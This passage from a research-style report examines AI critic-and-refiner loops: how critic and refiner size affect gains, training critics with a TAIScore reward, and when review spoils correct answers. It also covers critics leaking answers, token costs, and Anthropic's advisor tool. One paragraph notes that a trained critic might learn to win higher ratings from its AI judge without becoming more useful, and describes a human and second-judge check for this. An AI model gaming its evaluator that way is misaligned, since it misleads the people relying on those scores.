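| Qwen3-32B | 8 to 32 billion | +0.102 | +0.014 | +0.017 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 8 to 70 billion | +0.320 | +0.039 | +0.134 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8 to 70 billion | +0.331 | +0.005 | +0.146 |

The larger critics wrote better critiques in every case, but the refiners followed them no more closely, and sometimes less closely. Changing the refiner had a much larger effect than changing the critic. With the same draft and critique, replacing Qwen3-8B with Qwen3-32B as the refiner raised adherence by 1.001 and the gain by 0.314, more than three times the effect of the same change to the critic. For the Llama models, going from 8 billion to 70 billion parameters helped a little over twice as much in the refiner as in the critic.

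By the judge's scores, though, the larger critics were only slightly better, so the experiment can't show what a far better critique would achieve. The gains were also larger for the Llama models, where the critiques improved more. An increase of 0.094 is less trivial than it looks. It equals about 0.9 points on the 100-point scale that Kim and colleagues use elsewhere, close to the 0.97 points that Qwen3-8B gained by rewriting its drafts without a critique.

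One example shows how a better critique can be harder to use. The task was to revise a martial-arts story so that calligraphy shaped its characters, conflict and themes. The 8-billion-parameter critic's feedback was to add a former rival or confidant, link calligraphy to freedom, and show the effect on society in the ending. Qwen3-8B made most of these changes. The 32-billion-parameter critic's feedback called for a coordinated redesign of the symbolism, the antagonist's motives, the rival's role, the climax, the ending and the dialogue. Qwen3-8B added a few symbols and one subtler exchange, but did not connect the rival to the climax.

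| | Critique quality | Critique adherence |
|---|---|---|
| 8-billion critic | 8.33 | 8.75 |
| 32-billion critic | 9.00 | 3.50 |

Following a critique can also require something the refiner doesn't have. For a report on quantum computing, the larger critic's feedback called for named recent studies. The refiner added some, but its claims about them were poorly supported.

Kim and colleagues chose these examples because critique quality had risen and adherence had fallen, so the examples illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is. High adherence is also easier to achieve when a critique asks for less. A refiner that carries out half of an ambitious plan may improve a story more than one that carries out all of a modest plan. With Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B as refiners, the larger critic lowered average adherence but raised the average gain slightly.

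### Training a critic for its refiner

Kim and colleagues concluded that a critic should learn what its particular refiner can do, and they designed a reward for this called TAIScore (Targeted Actionable Improvement Score). A judge reads the task, the draft, the critique and the revision. It scores whether the critique identified a real weakness, whether the refiner followed it, whether the relevant part improved, and whether everything still fits the original task. It then gives a final score from 1 to 10.

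To train the critic, the researchers had it write four critiques of the same draft, and the same refiner revised the draft once with each. The training signal for each critique is its revision's score minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation. If the scores are 8, 6, 5 and 5, the average is 6 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the first critique gets (8 − 6)/1.22 ≈ 1.63 and the last two get about −0.82 each. Training makes critiques like the first more likely and those like the last two less likely. Because the draft and the refiner stay the same, differences in the scores come mainly from the critiques.

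The researchers then tested several kinds of feedback on drafts that had scored 72.33 out of 100. Qwen3-8B wrote every revision.

| Feedback given to the refiner | Improvement |
|---|---|
| None | +0.97 |
| The same general advice for every draft | +1.01 |
| The TAIScore critic's critique of a different draft | +0.55 |
| An untrained 120-billion critic | +1.49 |
| An 8-billion critic trained only to write good critiques | +1.90 |
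| An 8-billion critic trained only on whether the revision was better | +2.11 |
| An 8-billion critic trained with TAIScore | +2.78 |

The untrained critic, gpt-oss-120B, improved the refiner's score by only about half a point over revising with no critique. The much smaller TAIScore critic improved it by 1.81 points. The content of the critiques mattered, since the refiner did worse with a critique of another draft than with no critique.

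This result shows that training can matter more than a fifteenfold difference in size. It doesn't rule out a benefit from size, because the researchers did not train the 120-billion-parameter critic in the same way. The comparison also leaves out an untrained 8-billion-parameter critic, so we can't tell how much of the smaller critic's success came from training.

A critic trained for one refiner is less useful to another. In one study, researchers trained three critics from the same starting model, each for a different refiner. They then used each critic's critiques to produce better revisions for Qwen3-8B to learn from. Qwen3-8B improved by 3.63 points with the critic trained for it, 2.75 with the one trained for Qwen3-4B, and 2.29 with the one trained for Llama-3.2-3B.

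Earlier work had also trained critics on the results of revision. In *Training Language Model to Critique for Better Refinement* (2025), a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters revised better with these critics than without a critique. Critics trained by a rival method did worse than no critique. *RefCritic* (2025) used a critic with 14 billion parameters to supervise QwQ, a larger reasoning model, on competition maths. The critic raised QwQ's accuracy by 1.5% over a majority vote and by 1.1% over QwQ's critiques of its own work.

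A weaker solver can still write critiques that help a stronger one, and the quality of those critiques can affect how much they help. *Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) paired a model that solved 40.0% of a set of AIME problems with one that solved 71.7%. The weaker model's critiques raised the stronger model's score to 75.0%, which is only two more problems if the set contains the usual 60. In a separate comparison, the worst critiques helped least, and when the stronger model had 16 attempts at each problem, they left it slightly below its unaided result.

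AI models did nearly all the judging in Kim and colleagues' work, so the critic could have learned to get better ratings from its judge without becoming more useful. To test this, the researchers had Claude Opus 4.8 rescore 800 revisions. When both judges gave two revisions different scores, they ranked the same one higher 77.9% of the time.

Three students also compared texts for 50 writing tasks without knowing which system had produced them. They preferred the model trained with the TAIScore critic on 35 tasks and the model trained with the 120-billion-parameter critic on seven, and judged seven as ties. This is good evidence for the training method. But the students did not rate critiques or adherence, so the comparison of larger and smaller critics still depends on the AI judges.

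### When a weaker critic cost nearly ten points

*Prompt Codebooks* (Nath, Kumar and Lall, 2026) reports a much larger effect. Its system improves the instructions that a model receives before it answers. The system keeps 16 short instructions, such as a reminder to check each constraint, and combines four of them into a prompt for each question. During training, a critic compares the model's answer with the correct one and explains what went wrong, and another step uses the explanation to rewrite the instructions. The system doesn't use the critic after training.

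The model answering the questions was always Llama-3.1-8B. Its average score across six tests depended heavily on the critic:

| Critic used in training | Average score |
|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, with its own instructions also improving | 49.44 |
| Qwen3-8B | 46.58 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, with fixed instructions | 45.00 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 39.92 |
| No training of the instructions | 35.54 |

Replacing the 8-billion-parameter critic with the 3-billion one lowered performance by 9.52 points. A simple minimum size for critics can't explain both this drop and the results of Yang and colleagues, whose 0.6-billion critic improved the average result on all five tasks.

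A more likely explanation is that the model making the changes depended more on the critic. In an ordinary self-correction loop, the refiner receives the task and the draft, so it can find errors that the critic missed. In the system built by Nath and colleagues, the step that rewrites an instruction receives only that instruction and the feedback on it, not the question or the correct answer. In the formula above, u is close to zero, so a better critique has far more room to help.

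Mistakes can also accumulate. The system goes through up to 150 training questions 50 times, for as many as 7,500 critiques, and each can change the instructions for later questions. In a single round of self-correction, a bad critique affects only one answer. Nath and colleagues also kept the critic the same size but made its output more random. On questions that require facts from several documents, this lowered the score from 54.89 to 41.67, so the quality of the feedback mattered in this system.

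On a test of following precise instructions, the model did worse with the 3-billion-parameter critic than with no critic. It scored 28.53 with the critic, compared with 30.95 with no special instructions and 29.48 when the system kept its original instructions throughout.

The critic also had the correct answer, so its main job was to explain errors. Olausson and colleagues similarly used unit tests to detect errors, and found that a stronger model's explanations helped a weaker model fix its code. In both experiments, the stronger critic helped even though it did not have to decide whether the answer was wrong.

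Yet *Prompt Codebooks* also reports a result that counts against choosing a critic by how well it solves problems. Working alone, Qwen3-8B averaged 45.23 on the six tests, well above Llama-3.1-8B's 35.54, but it was the less useful critic by 2.86 points. One possible reason is that a Llama critic writes feedback that suits a Llama model better, much as the critics trained for a particular refiner did. This need not conflict with Lu and colleagues' finding that models catch more errors made by models from other families, because a critic that has the correct answer depends less on being from a different family to notice mistakes.

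A designer can estimate how much a better critic could help before paying for one. The designer has the refiner revise a sample of wrong drafts, once with no critique and once with careful critiques written by someone who has the correct answers. If the refiner does well both times, it can already find most of the errors itself. If it does badly both times, a stronger critic is unlikely to help, and the better model should be used as the refiner instead.

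## When does a critic make the result worse?

A critic makes the result worse when the loop spoils more answers than it repairs. This becomes more likely as the generator improves, because there are more correct answers to spoil and fewer wrong ones to repair. Testing the critic only on wrong drafts can't reveal this problem, so a designer also needs to test it on correct ones.

### The arithmetic of one round

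Five quantities determine what one round of critique and revision does to accuracy:

- a is the share of the generator's answers that are correct.
- d is the error detection rate.
- e is the false alarm rate.
- r is the chance that the refiner repairs a wrong answer that the critic has flagged.
- h is the chance that the refiner spoils a correct answer that the critic has flagged.

Suppose that answers the critic accepts stay as they are. Wrong answers make up 1 − a of the total. The critic flags a share d of them, and the refiner repairs a share r of those. In the same way, the loop spoils a share eh of the correct answers. The new accuracy is:

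a′ = a + (1 − a)dr − aeh

The critic helps if the repairs outnumber the spoiled answers, which means that:

dr / eh > a / (1 − a)

The right-hand side is the ratio of correct answers to wrong ones, which rises quickly as the generator becomes more accurate. *Correction and Corruption* (Reitich, 2026) gives the ratio as 3 when the generator is 75% accurate and 19 when it is 95% accurate. At 95%, a loop that spoils more than one in 19 correct answers lowers accuracy even if it repairs every error.

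Solving the condition for a gives the accuracy below which the critic helps:

a < dr / (dr + eh)

Here are two cases with the same false alarm rate and the same refiner:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy before review (a) | 0.5 | 0.9 |
| Error detection rate (d) | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| False alarm rate (e) | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Chance of repairing or spoiling a flagged answer (r and h) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
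| Gained from repairs | 17 points | 0.85 points |
| Lost from spoiled answers | 2.5 points | 4.5 points |
| Net change | +14.5 points | −3.65 points |
| Break-even accuracy | 87.2% | 63.0% |

The two values of d are the measured rates at which one verifier caught errors by Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-32B in the experiment by Zhou and colleagues. The other numbers are illustrative. The second case may be too pessimistic, because verifiers in that experiment also accepted more of the correct answers from stronger generators. The false alarm rate would have to fall to about 1.9% for the second loop to break even.

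The loss comes mainly from the critic objecting to correct answers, not from the errors it misses. If the critic caught 68% of the stronger generator's errors too, the loop would still lose 1.1 points, and if it caught all of them, the loop would gain only half a point. When a generator is right nine times out of ten, the designer mainly needs a critic that leaves correct answers alone.

### How often models spoil their own answers

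Other researchers have split self-correction in the same way. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence v.s. Critique*, call the share of correct answers that stay correct the Confidence Level, which equals 1 − eh. Their Critique Score is the share of wrong answers that become correct, which equals dr. They measured both for 11 models by asking each model the same question again after its first answer. These are some of the results on maths word problems:

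| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Correct answers spoiled | Wrong answers repaired | Break-even accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 71.0% | 78.1% | 8.3% | 44.9% | 84% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 81.3% | 84.0% | 4.4% | 33.8% | 88% |
| Llama 3 70B | 90.7% | 92.7% | 2.7% | 48.1% | 95% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 93.6% | 92.1% | 3.2% | 23.9% | 88% |

(The last column follows from the two before it.)

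GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4 Turbo have almost the same break-even accuracy. GPT-3.5 Turbo started below it and became more accurate, while GPT-4 Turbo started above it and became less accurate. But GPT-4 Turbo changed a smaller share of its correct answers to wrong ones, so a fall in accuracy doesn't by itself mean that a model reviews badly.

Changing the prompt mostly reduced one kind of mistake while increasing the other. When told to look for errors, Llama 3 8B repaired 47.9% of wrong answers, up from 44.9%, but spoiled 22.3% of correct ones, up from 8.3%. Those rates imply a final accuracy of about 69%, which is lower than with no review.

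More recent models have the same problem. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, had 29 open models revise their own answers on up to three tasks each. Always accepting the revision lowered accuracy in 39 of the 82 combinations of model and task. On yes-or-no questions about a passage, Llama-3.1-70B corrected 35.0% of its wrong answers but made 5.4% of its correct answers wrong, so its accuracy fell by 1.1 points. Olmo-3.1-32B corrected 20.7% of its wrong answers but made just 1.4% of its correct answers wrong, so its accuracy rose by 1.7 points.

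Some models gained much more on the maths problems. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy rose from 17.4% to 43.0%, even though it changed 19.1% of its correct answers to wrong ones. These gains are hard to interpret because the first answers were unusually poor. Qwen2.5-7B solved only 21.7% of these problems at first, compared with 91.9% in the experiment by Yang, Zhang and colleagues. The set-up probably made the first answers worse, which left a lot of room for improvement.

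Total accuracy alone doesn't show how many wrong answers a revision corrected and how many correct answers it spoiled. In experiments by Huang and colleagues, GPT-4 went from 191 correct answers out of 200 to 183 after one round of self-correction. Reitich calculates that it could have corrected anywhere from none to all nine of its errors, and so spoiled between 8 and 17 correct answers. Finding the actual numbers requires a record of each answer before and after revision.

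In all these experiments, the models reviewed their own work. The results give realistic values for dr and eh, but an outside critic could have quite different rates.

### What happens over several rounds

Each new round applies the same equation to the answers from the previous one. If the rates stay constant, accuracy settles where repairs and spoiled answers balance, which is the break-even accuracy:

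a* = dr / (dr + eh)

After t rounds, accuracy is:

a(t) = a* + (1 − dr − eh)^t × (a − a*)

The generator's initial accuracy affects how long this takes but not where it ends. With the numbers from the two worked cases, the loop does this:

| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| First answers | 50.0% | 90.0% |
| After one round | 64.5% | 86.4% |
| After three rounds | 78.7% | 80.5% |
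| After many rounds | 87.2% | 63.0% |

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) derived this formula in *A Probabilistic Inference Scaling Theory for LLM Self-Correction* and tested it over five rounds. Their predictions, based on rates measured in a single round, closely matched the results of the other rounds. Changing the initial accuracy did not change the final accuracy. They tested the formula only on models that reconsidered their own answers, not with a separate critic.

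With constant rates, a loop that improves accuracy in the first round can't reduce it in a later one, so if accuracy rises and then falls, the rates must have changed. One likely cause is that the loop repairs the easy errors first and leaves the hard ones. False alarms can also become more common. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* (2026), models became much worse at recognising correct answers as the rounds went on, and when a model checked its own work, it broke more answers than it fixed.

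The chance of repair may also depend on the generator. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) proposes that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors. Calculation mistakes made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek's. Over three rounds, GPT-3.5 corrected 68% of its errors, while DeepSeek corrected about 20% and hardly improved after the first round. So few models are weak evidence for a general rule, but if the rule holds, a stronger generator lowers r as well as d, and the break-even accuracy falls further.

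### Repairs and damage in the same loop

In *Refining Over Resampling*, Bilal, Mohsin and colleagues (2026) tracked both improvements and deteriorations over four rounds. Four open models each wrote eight solutions to a maths problem, then criticised and corrected every solution separately. The final answer was the most common one among the eight.

For some models and rounds, corrections to individual solutions turned more right answers wrong than wrong answers right. But the majority answer kept changing from wrong to right across the rounds and seldom changed back. A mistaken correction to one solution usually can't change the vote, while a loop with a single draft lacks this protection.

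The critique contributed little of the gain. On one set of maths problems, a Qwen model with 1.5 billion parameters scored 29.4% with a majority vote over eight solutions. Four rounds of rewriting without a critique raised the score to 55.6%, and adding the critique raised it to 58.0%. Rewriting also used far more computation than the majority vote, and the comparison doesn't account for this.

In one of the eight published solutions, a bad critique did no harm. The solution already had the correct angle, 28°, but its reasoning was faulty. In the second round, the critic objected and proposed the equation 124 + x + 90 = 180, which would make the angle −34°. The corrector ignored that equation, rebuilt the argument and kept 28°. Another solution was right in the second and third rounds but became wrong in the fourth, when the critic failed to notice a new mistake.

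### Objections to answers that were right

The false alarm rate for critiques includes invented faults as well as wrong verdicts. An early example is CriticGPT, which OpenAI trained to find bugs in code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) found that such critics caught more bugs than paid human reviewers but also reported bugs that did not exist. Human reviewers who worked with the critic caught about as many bugs as the critic alone and invented fewer. A self-correction loop has no human reviewer, so invented bugs go straight to the refiner.

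Whether a critic does damage depends on h, the chance that the refiner gives up a correct answer. In *ReCrit*, Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested this by having a model answer a science question and then sending it a stock comment that expressed disagreement or agreement, or just asked it to check. The comments contained nothing about the question, so they gave the model no new reason to change its answer.

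On biology questions, the accuracy of Qwen3-max fell from 51.16% to 48.84%. It corrected wrong answers on 4.65% of all questions but changed right answers to wrong ones on 6.98%, losing about 14% of its originally correct answers. (The paper's introduction describes the 6.98% as a share of the correct answers, but in the results table it is a share of all questions.) The same model's accuracy rose slightly on chemistry and earth science questions.

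Xu and colleagues then trained smaller models to react better to feedback. They gave a score of 1 for correcting a wrong answer and 0.6 for keeping a right one, and subtracted 1 for spoiling a right answer and 0.1 for leaving a wrong one wrong. These are the averages over the three subjects for a model with 9 billion parameters:

| Training | Questions corrected | Questions spoiled | Accuracy after feedback |
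|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.78% | 2.68% | 45.40% |
| Reward only for a correct final answer | 3.89% | 3.72% | 45.03% |
| Separate scores for each kind of change | 8.11% | 1.68% | 53.00% |
| The same, plus a model that chooses the final answer | 13.54% | 4.58% | 55.59% |

Rewarding only the final answer made the model correct more wrong answers but also spoil more correct ones, so accuracy barely changed. Separate scores led to more corrections and fewer spoiled answers. Adding a model that read the candidate answers and picked one raised accuracy further. The full system spoiled more correct answers than the untrained model did, but it made up for this by correcting many more wrong ones.

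### Does a weaker generator defer more to a stronger critic?

A weaker generator might accept a stronger critic's mistakes because it can't check them. If so, h would rise with the gap in ability, and part of the benefit of a stronger critic would disappear. None of the experiments here tests this directly. In the closest evidence on refiners, a very small one sometimes followed misleading advice that a large one ignored.

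Reitich tested a closely related question. Llama 3.2 solved 419 of 500 arithmetic problems alone, and a Mistral model solved 173. Each model then tried the problems again after reading the other's worked solutions.

| | Correct alone | Spoiled | Wrong alone | Repaired | Accuracy afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, after reading Mistral's solutions | 419 | 114 | 81 | 32 | 67.4% |
| Mistral, after reading Llama 3.2's solutions | 173 | 10 | 327 | 263 | 85.2% |

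Llama 3.2, the stronger model, lost 27% of its correct answers, while Mistral lost 6%. Llama 3.2 seems to have deferred more, but it also had many more chances to be misled because Mistral's solutions were wrong much more often.

If the two models' errors were independent, Llama 3.2 would have read a wrong solution for about 274 of the problems it had solved correctly, and Mistral for about 28. If the models abandoned correct answers only after reading wrong solutions, Llama 3.2 did so in about 42% of those cases and Mistral in about 36%. By this rough estimate, Mistral, the weaker model, deferred slightly less often.

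The errors probably weren't independent, though, because both models were more likely to fail on the harder problems. If Mistral had read a wrong solution to only 20 of the problems it had solved, it would have abandoned its correct answer in 50% of cases, compared with 43% for Llama 3.2. The published counts therefore don't show which model gave up correct answers more often. The models also read complete solutions, which may persuade a model more or less than a critique does.

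Researchers could test this by giving the same false critiques to weaker and stronger generators, on problems that all of them had solved. They could also name the model that wrote the critique in only some trials, to see whether generators accept false critiques because they defer to the critic's reputation or because they can't check the argument.

Giving a model extra material can make its revisions worse, whoever wrote the material. Reitich had Llama 3.2 revise 357 of its own programs that already passed their tests. It broke 28 of them when it saw only the task and its program, and 100 when it also saw material from Mistral. All the programs worked at the start, so the experiment didn't test whether the same material would have repaired broken ones.

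### Reviewing only doubtful answers

A designer can keep correct answers away from the critic by sending it only the answers that seem doubtful. This helps if accuracy in the doubtful group is below the break-even level, which was 63% in the second worked case. Suppose a filter withholds 80% of the answers, of which 98% are correct, and sends the critic the other 20%, of which 58% are correct. The generator's overall accuracy is still 90%, but the loop now gains 0.13 points instead of losing 3.65. That gain is too small to justify much expense.

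Zhang tested filters that look at the first answer, including the model's confidence in it, and predict whether revision will help. The results varied widely:

| Model and task | Never revise | Always revise | Revise when the filter recommends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, questions about a passage | 80.8% | 72.3% | 86.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths word problems | 17.4% | 43.0% | 43.6% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B, cause and effect | 56.1% | 83.7% | 56.1% |

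The filter turned a large loss into a gain with Qwen2.5-7B, but it blocked a gain of more than 27 points with Qwen3-Coder-30B. A designer should therefore compare a filter both with keeping every first answer and with accepting every revision, because a filter may beat the first answers only because revision helps. Zhang calls these results exploratory because the surviving records don't confirm that every filter was tested on questions separate from those used to build it.

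### Letting the refiner refuse, and checking the revision

The refiner can also act as a safeguard if its instructions let it reject criticism, but they must still let it accept valid criticism. One of Zhang's prompts made the previous answer the default and allowed a change only if the model could identify a definite contradiction. With this prompt, OLMo-3-7B had the same 533 correct answers out of 1,319 before and after the review. The review fixed no wrong answers, so the computation was wasted.

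Another rule is to keep the original unless the revision is better. Let p be the chance that a final check accepts a change from wrong to right, and q the chance that it accepts a change from right to wrong. The net gain becomes:

(1 − a)drp − aehq

In the second worked case, the loop improves the result if q is less than about a fifth of p. With p = 0.8 and q = 0.1, the loss of 3.65 points becomes a gain of 0.23 points.

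A check with such a low q is hard to find. If the critic rejected a correct answer because it had solved the problem wrongly, it will probably prefer a revision that matches its mistake. A different model would be a better judge, and tests that run the code would be better still. *ExeCRE* (2026) estimates how reliable the feedback from running the code is before the model acts on it. It criticised far fewer correct programs than two other methods did, and accuracy did not fall in the early rounds.

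The two kinds of mistake may also not be equally bad. If spoiling a correct answer is λ times as bad as leaving a wrong one unrepaired, the critic is worthwhile only when (1 − a)dr is greater than λaeh. For a program that already works in production, λ could be much higher than 1.

### When to stop

The simplest stopping rule ends the loop for an answer as soon as the critic accepts it, so correct answers face fewer false alarms. If the critic and refiner make a fresh, independent attempt each round, with the rates from the worked cases, the stronger generator would end at 86.6% under this rule, compared with 63.0% under endless review. The weaker one would end at 73.8%, well below the 87.2% it could otherwise reach, because the critic would accept many wrong answers. The rule therefore suits a strong generator better than a weak one. These figures are only a guide, because real critics may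 repeat the same verdict on an unchanged answer.

Limiting the number of rounds also reduces the damage from rates that get worse as they continue. *CyberCorrect* (2026) instead uses the detected errors to decide whether to continue. After each round, a separate step assesses the errors' type, severity and location, and the loop continues only if the output has not yet converged. In the tests by Bilal and colleagues, more rounds did not reliably help. With eight solutions per problem, the smallest Qwen model solved 25.0% of a set of competition problems after two rounds, 27.5% after three, 32.5% after four and 27.5% after five. One problem seems to account for 2.5 points, so four rounds may not be the best number.

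A designer can choose between these rules by running a trial on tasks with known answers and recording whether each answer was right before and after revision. The trial needs the same mix of easy and hard tasks as the real system. When Reitich used average rates from a mixed set of arithmetic problems to predict accuracy at a single level of difficulty, the predictions for one pair of models were wrong by about 7 points on average. Using separate rates for each level cut the error to about 4.

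## Is a strong critic worth its cost when the strong model could do the task itself?

A strong critic is worth its cost mainly when an answer takes much more work to write than to review, and when the weaker model can act on good advice. On short tasks, the stronger model can often write its own answer for less than it costs to criticise the weaker model's. Few experiments test this directly, because most compare the self-correction loop only with the weaker model working alone.

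### The comparisons a fair test needs

When a loop with a strong critic beats the weaker model's first draft, the criticism is only one possible cause. Four other set-ups help to separate the causes:

| Set-up to compare with the loop | What the comparison shows |
|---|---|
| The stronger model does the whole task (the strong-alone baseline) | Whether criticising is a better use of the stronger model than solving |
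| The weaker model criticises itself in the same way | How much of the gain needs the stronger model |
| The refiner rewrites the draft without a critique | How much comes from simply having a second try |
| The weaker model makes more attempts, at the same total cost | Whether the money would buy more as extra samples |

Experiments usually include one or two of these comparisons. For example, Olausson and colleagues compared a stronger model's feedback with the weaker model's own feedback and with fresh attempts by the weaker model.

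The studies that also tested the strong model alone got widely different results. ChatGPT did far better alone than when it criticised and rewrote Vicuna-13B's drafts, whereas GPT-4o did as well by filtering Qwen3-4B's answers as by solving the problems itself. One likely reason is that Qwen3-4B could already solve nearly all the problems it was given, while Vicuna-13B failed most of the ones it was given.

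### What a critique costs

AI companies charge for each token that a model reads or writes, and writing costs more. *Cost Optimization on the Claude API* (Lehrburger, 2026) lists Anthropic's August 2026 prices for its Claude models. Opus 5 cost $5 per million tokens read and $25 per million written. Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, cost $1 and $5.

Suppose that Haiku writes the draft and the revision, and Opus criticises the draft once. The task description is 1,000 tokens long. The critique takes 1,600 tokens, of which 1,000 are reasoning that Haiku never sees. If both models write answers of the same length, the costs in US cents are:

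| | 1,000-token answer | 4,000-token answer | 20,000-token answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku's draft | 0.6 | 2.1 | 10.1 |
| Opus's critique | 5.0 | 6.5 | 14.5 |
| Haiku's revision | 0.8 | 2.6 | 12.2 |
| Whole loop | 6.4 | 11.2 | 36.8 |
| Opus alone | 3.0 | 10.5 | 50.5 |

The loop is cheaper than Opus alone only when answers are longer than about 4,700 tokens. If Sonnet 5, at $2 and $10, replaced Haiku, the loop would cost more than Opus alone at any length. The loop would cost less if the refiner edited a few lines instead of rewriting everything, and more if it ran a second round.

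By the same figures, critiquing and revising the 4,000-token answer costs about as much as four more drafts from Haiku. If a test or a majority vote can pick out the right draft, the money may be better spent on those drafts.

Price per token can also mislead. Lehrburger recommends measuring the cost of a finished task, because a more expensive model may need fewer steps. Another Anthropic guide, *Reducing cost and improving performance with Claude Platform* (Martin, 2026), reports that Claude Fable 5.1 at low effort matched the older Fable 5 at high effort on a programming test for a third of the cost. Part of the saving came from a lower price for rereading stored text, but the newer model would have been about 40% cheaper even at the old price. A fair comparison should therefore include the stronger model working alone at low effort.

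Martin also gives an example in which a better prompt raised the weaker model's score, which a designer might otherwise use a critic to do. On a set of customer-support tickets, Opus 5 scored 98.9% at 2.6 cents per ticket and Sonnet 5 scored 88.9% at 1 cent. An automated search then used Sonnet's failures to add the missing rules to its prompt, which raised its score to 98.9% without changing its cost. But the search had learned from those same tickets, and on 14 new ones Sonnet scored 90.5%.

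Wrong answers also add to the cost. Teaching slides from UT Austin divide the total cost, including human review and rework, by the number of results that pass a quality check. In the example with 20,000-token answers, the loop costs 27% less than Opus. Suppose the loop is right 80% of the time and Opus 95%, and finding and redoing a wrong answer costs $1. The expected cost is then 36.8 + 20 = 56.8 cents for the loop and 50.5 + 5 = 55.5 cents for Opus, which makes the loop slightly more expensive.

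### When the critic passes on its own answer

A critic can raise the score without correcting anything if it solves the task itself and writes its solution into the critique, where the refiner copies it. This is called answer leakage. In the example from Xi and colleagues, the critic identified the faulty step and also gave the correct count.

In the extreme case, the critic always works out its own answer, objects whenever the draft differs from it, and states the answer. The refiner always copies it. Let s be the chance that the critic's answer is right. If it is right, a correct draft survives and a wrong one becomes correct. If it is wrong, a correct draft becomes wrong and a wrong draft stays wrong. The loop's accuracy is therefore:

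a′ = s

The formula does not include the generator's accuracy. If the generator were right 40% of the time and the critic 80%, the gain would be 40 percentage points, which looks like excellent criticism. But the critic would have scored the same 80% by doing the task alone, without the draft and the revision.

Leakage, where the critic's feedback gives away the answer, may not matter to someone who only wants a correct answer. It matters more to a designer who wants to know whether the loop will work on problems the critic can't solve. A critic that helps by giving away answers will not be useful on those problems, but it might still be useful if it helps by pointing out errors.

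A designer could test for leakage by deleting final answers and replacement code from the critiques and rerunning the revisions, or by giving the refiner only the critic's answer. If deleting the answers and code removes most of the gain and giving only the answer preserves it, the loop depends on the critic to solve the task. Jiang and colleagues guarded against leakage by having their feedback model withhold the correct answers.

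The line between a critique and an answer isn't always clear. Telling a refiner that a 20 has become a 16 almost gives it the solution to a simple equation, while telling it where the bug is in a long program may leave most of the work still to do. Deleting every hint of the answer from a good critique could therefore make it look worse than it is.

### Advice during the work

Anthropic sells a version of the strong critic that gives advice before the draft is finished. Its April 2026 post *The advisor strategy* describes a tool that lets a cheaper model consult a more expensive one. Sonnet or Haiku does the whole task, including searching the web or running code, and calls Opus when it reaches a decision it can't resolve. Opus reads the work so far and returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop, and the cheaper model carries on. Opus never uses tools or writes any of the final output.

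The company's own tests of Sonnet 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, with Opus 4.6 as the advisor, gave these results:

- On SWE-bench Multilingual, which has programming problems in nine languages, the advisor raised Sonnet's score by 2.7 percentage points and lowered the cost per task by 11.9%. A secondary article, besthub.dev's *Can Opus + Sonnet Advisor Cut Costs While Raising AI Benchmark Scores?*, puts the scores at 72.1% and 74.8%.
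- On BrowseComp, which tests finding information on the web, the advisor raised Haiku's score from 19.7% to 41.2%. That was 29% below Sonnet's score without an advisor, at 85% lower cost per task.

Adding a call to an expensive model can lower the total cost, because the advice is short and a good plan can save the cheaper model many failed attempts. But in the programming comparison, Sonnet used extended thinking when it worked alone and not when it had the advisor, so some of the saving may come from that change. The version with the advisor also received Anthropic's suggested instructions for programming.

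The post recommends that developers test Sonnet alone, Sonnet with Opus, and Opus alone. Its text gives no score for Opus alone, although it advertises results near Opus's level. It also gives no result for Sonnet stopping to advise itself, so readers can't tell how much of the gain depended on using a stronger model.

The tool is still in its test phase and now supports much newer models. In Anthropic's current documentation, *Advisor tool*, the model doing the work can be anything from Haiku 4.5 to Fable 5.2, and the advisors include Opus 5.5, Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. An advisor must be at least as capable as the model it advises, and equally capable models can advise each other. All supported models are Claude models, so developers can't use the tool to get advice from another company's model.

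A critic that reviews finished drafts can object to a correct answer and cause the refiner to make it wrong. Advice given before the work starts avoids this risk because there is no answer yet, though the advisor can still recommend a bad approach. Early advice can also prevent a mistake that would affect every later step. But the cheaper model decides when to call the advisor, and it may never do so if it is confidently wrong.

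Anthropic's suggested instructions partly deal with this by telling the cheaper model to consult the advisor before it starts substantive work and again before it finishes. *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool*, the guide for Anthropic's programming assistant Claude Code, also lists the end of a task as a time to consult the advisor. This final consultation is close to an ordinary review and has the same risk of false alarms.

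The timing of consultations had large effects in the company's tests. A reminder to consult the advisor raised Haiku 4.5's success rate by about 7 points. On tasks where the cheaper model would normally have waited until at least the seventh step to consult, a reminder before the second step coincided with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because the advisor had too little to read. Requiring a consultation before the first file change raised Haiku's success rate by about 7.5 points on programming tasks, but a similar rule lowered success rates by about 4 points on web research.

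The documentation also says that the benefit shrinks as the cheaper model approaches the advisor's ability. It describes the tool as a poor fit for single questions, where there is nothing to plan, and for work in which every step needs the stronger model.

Advice usually takes 400 to 700 tokens, or 1,400 to 1,800 including the advisor's reasoning, though hard problems can take several times as much. When Anthropic capped the total at 2,048 tokens on a set of hard reasoning problems, the average length fell to about a seventh of what it had been. There was no detectable loss of quality, but a small loss would have been hard to detect with only 40 problems per setting.

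Answer leakage is hard to check when Opus 5.5 is the advisor, because the advice reaches the cheaper model in encrypted form and the developer can't read it. To find out whether the advice contains hints or complete solutions, a developer has to use an advisor whose text is visible, such as Opus 4.8.

### A stronger critic for programming agents

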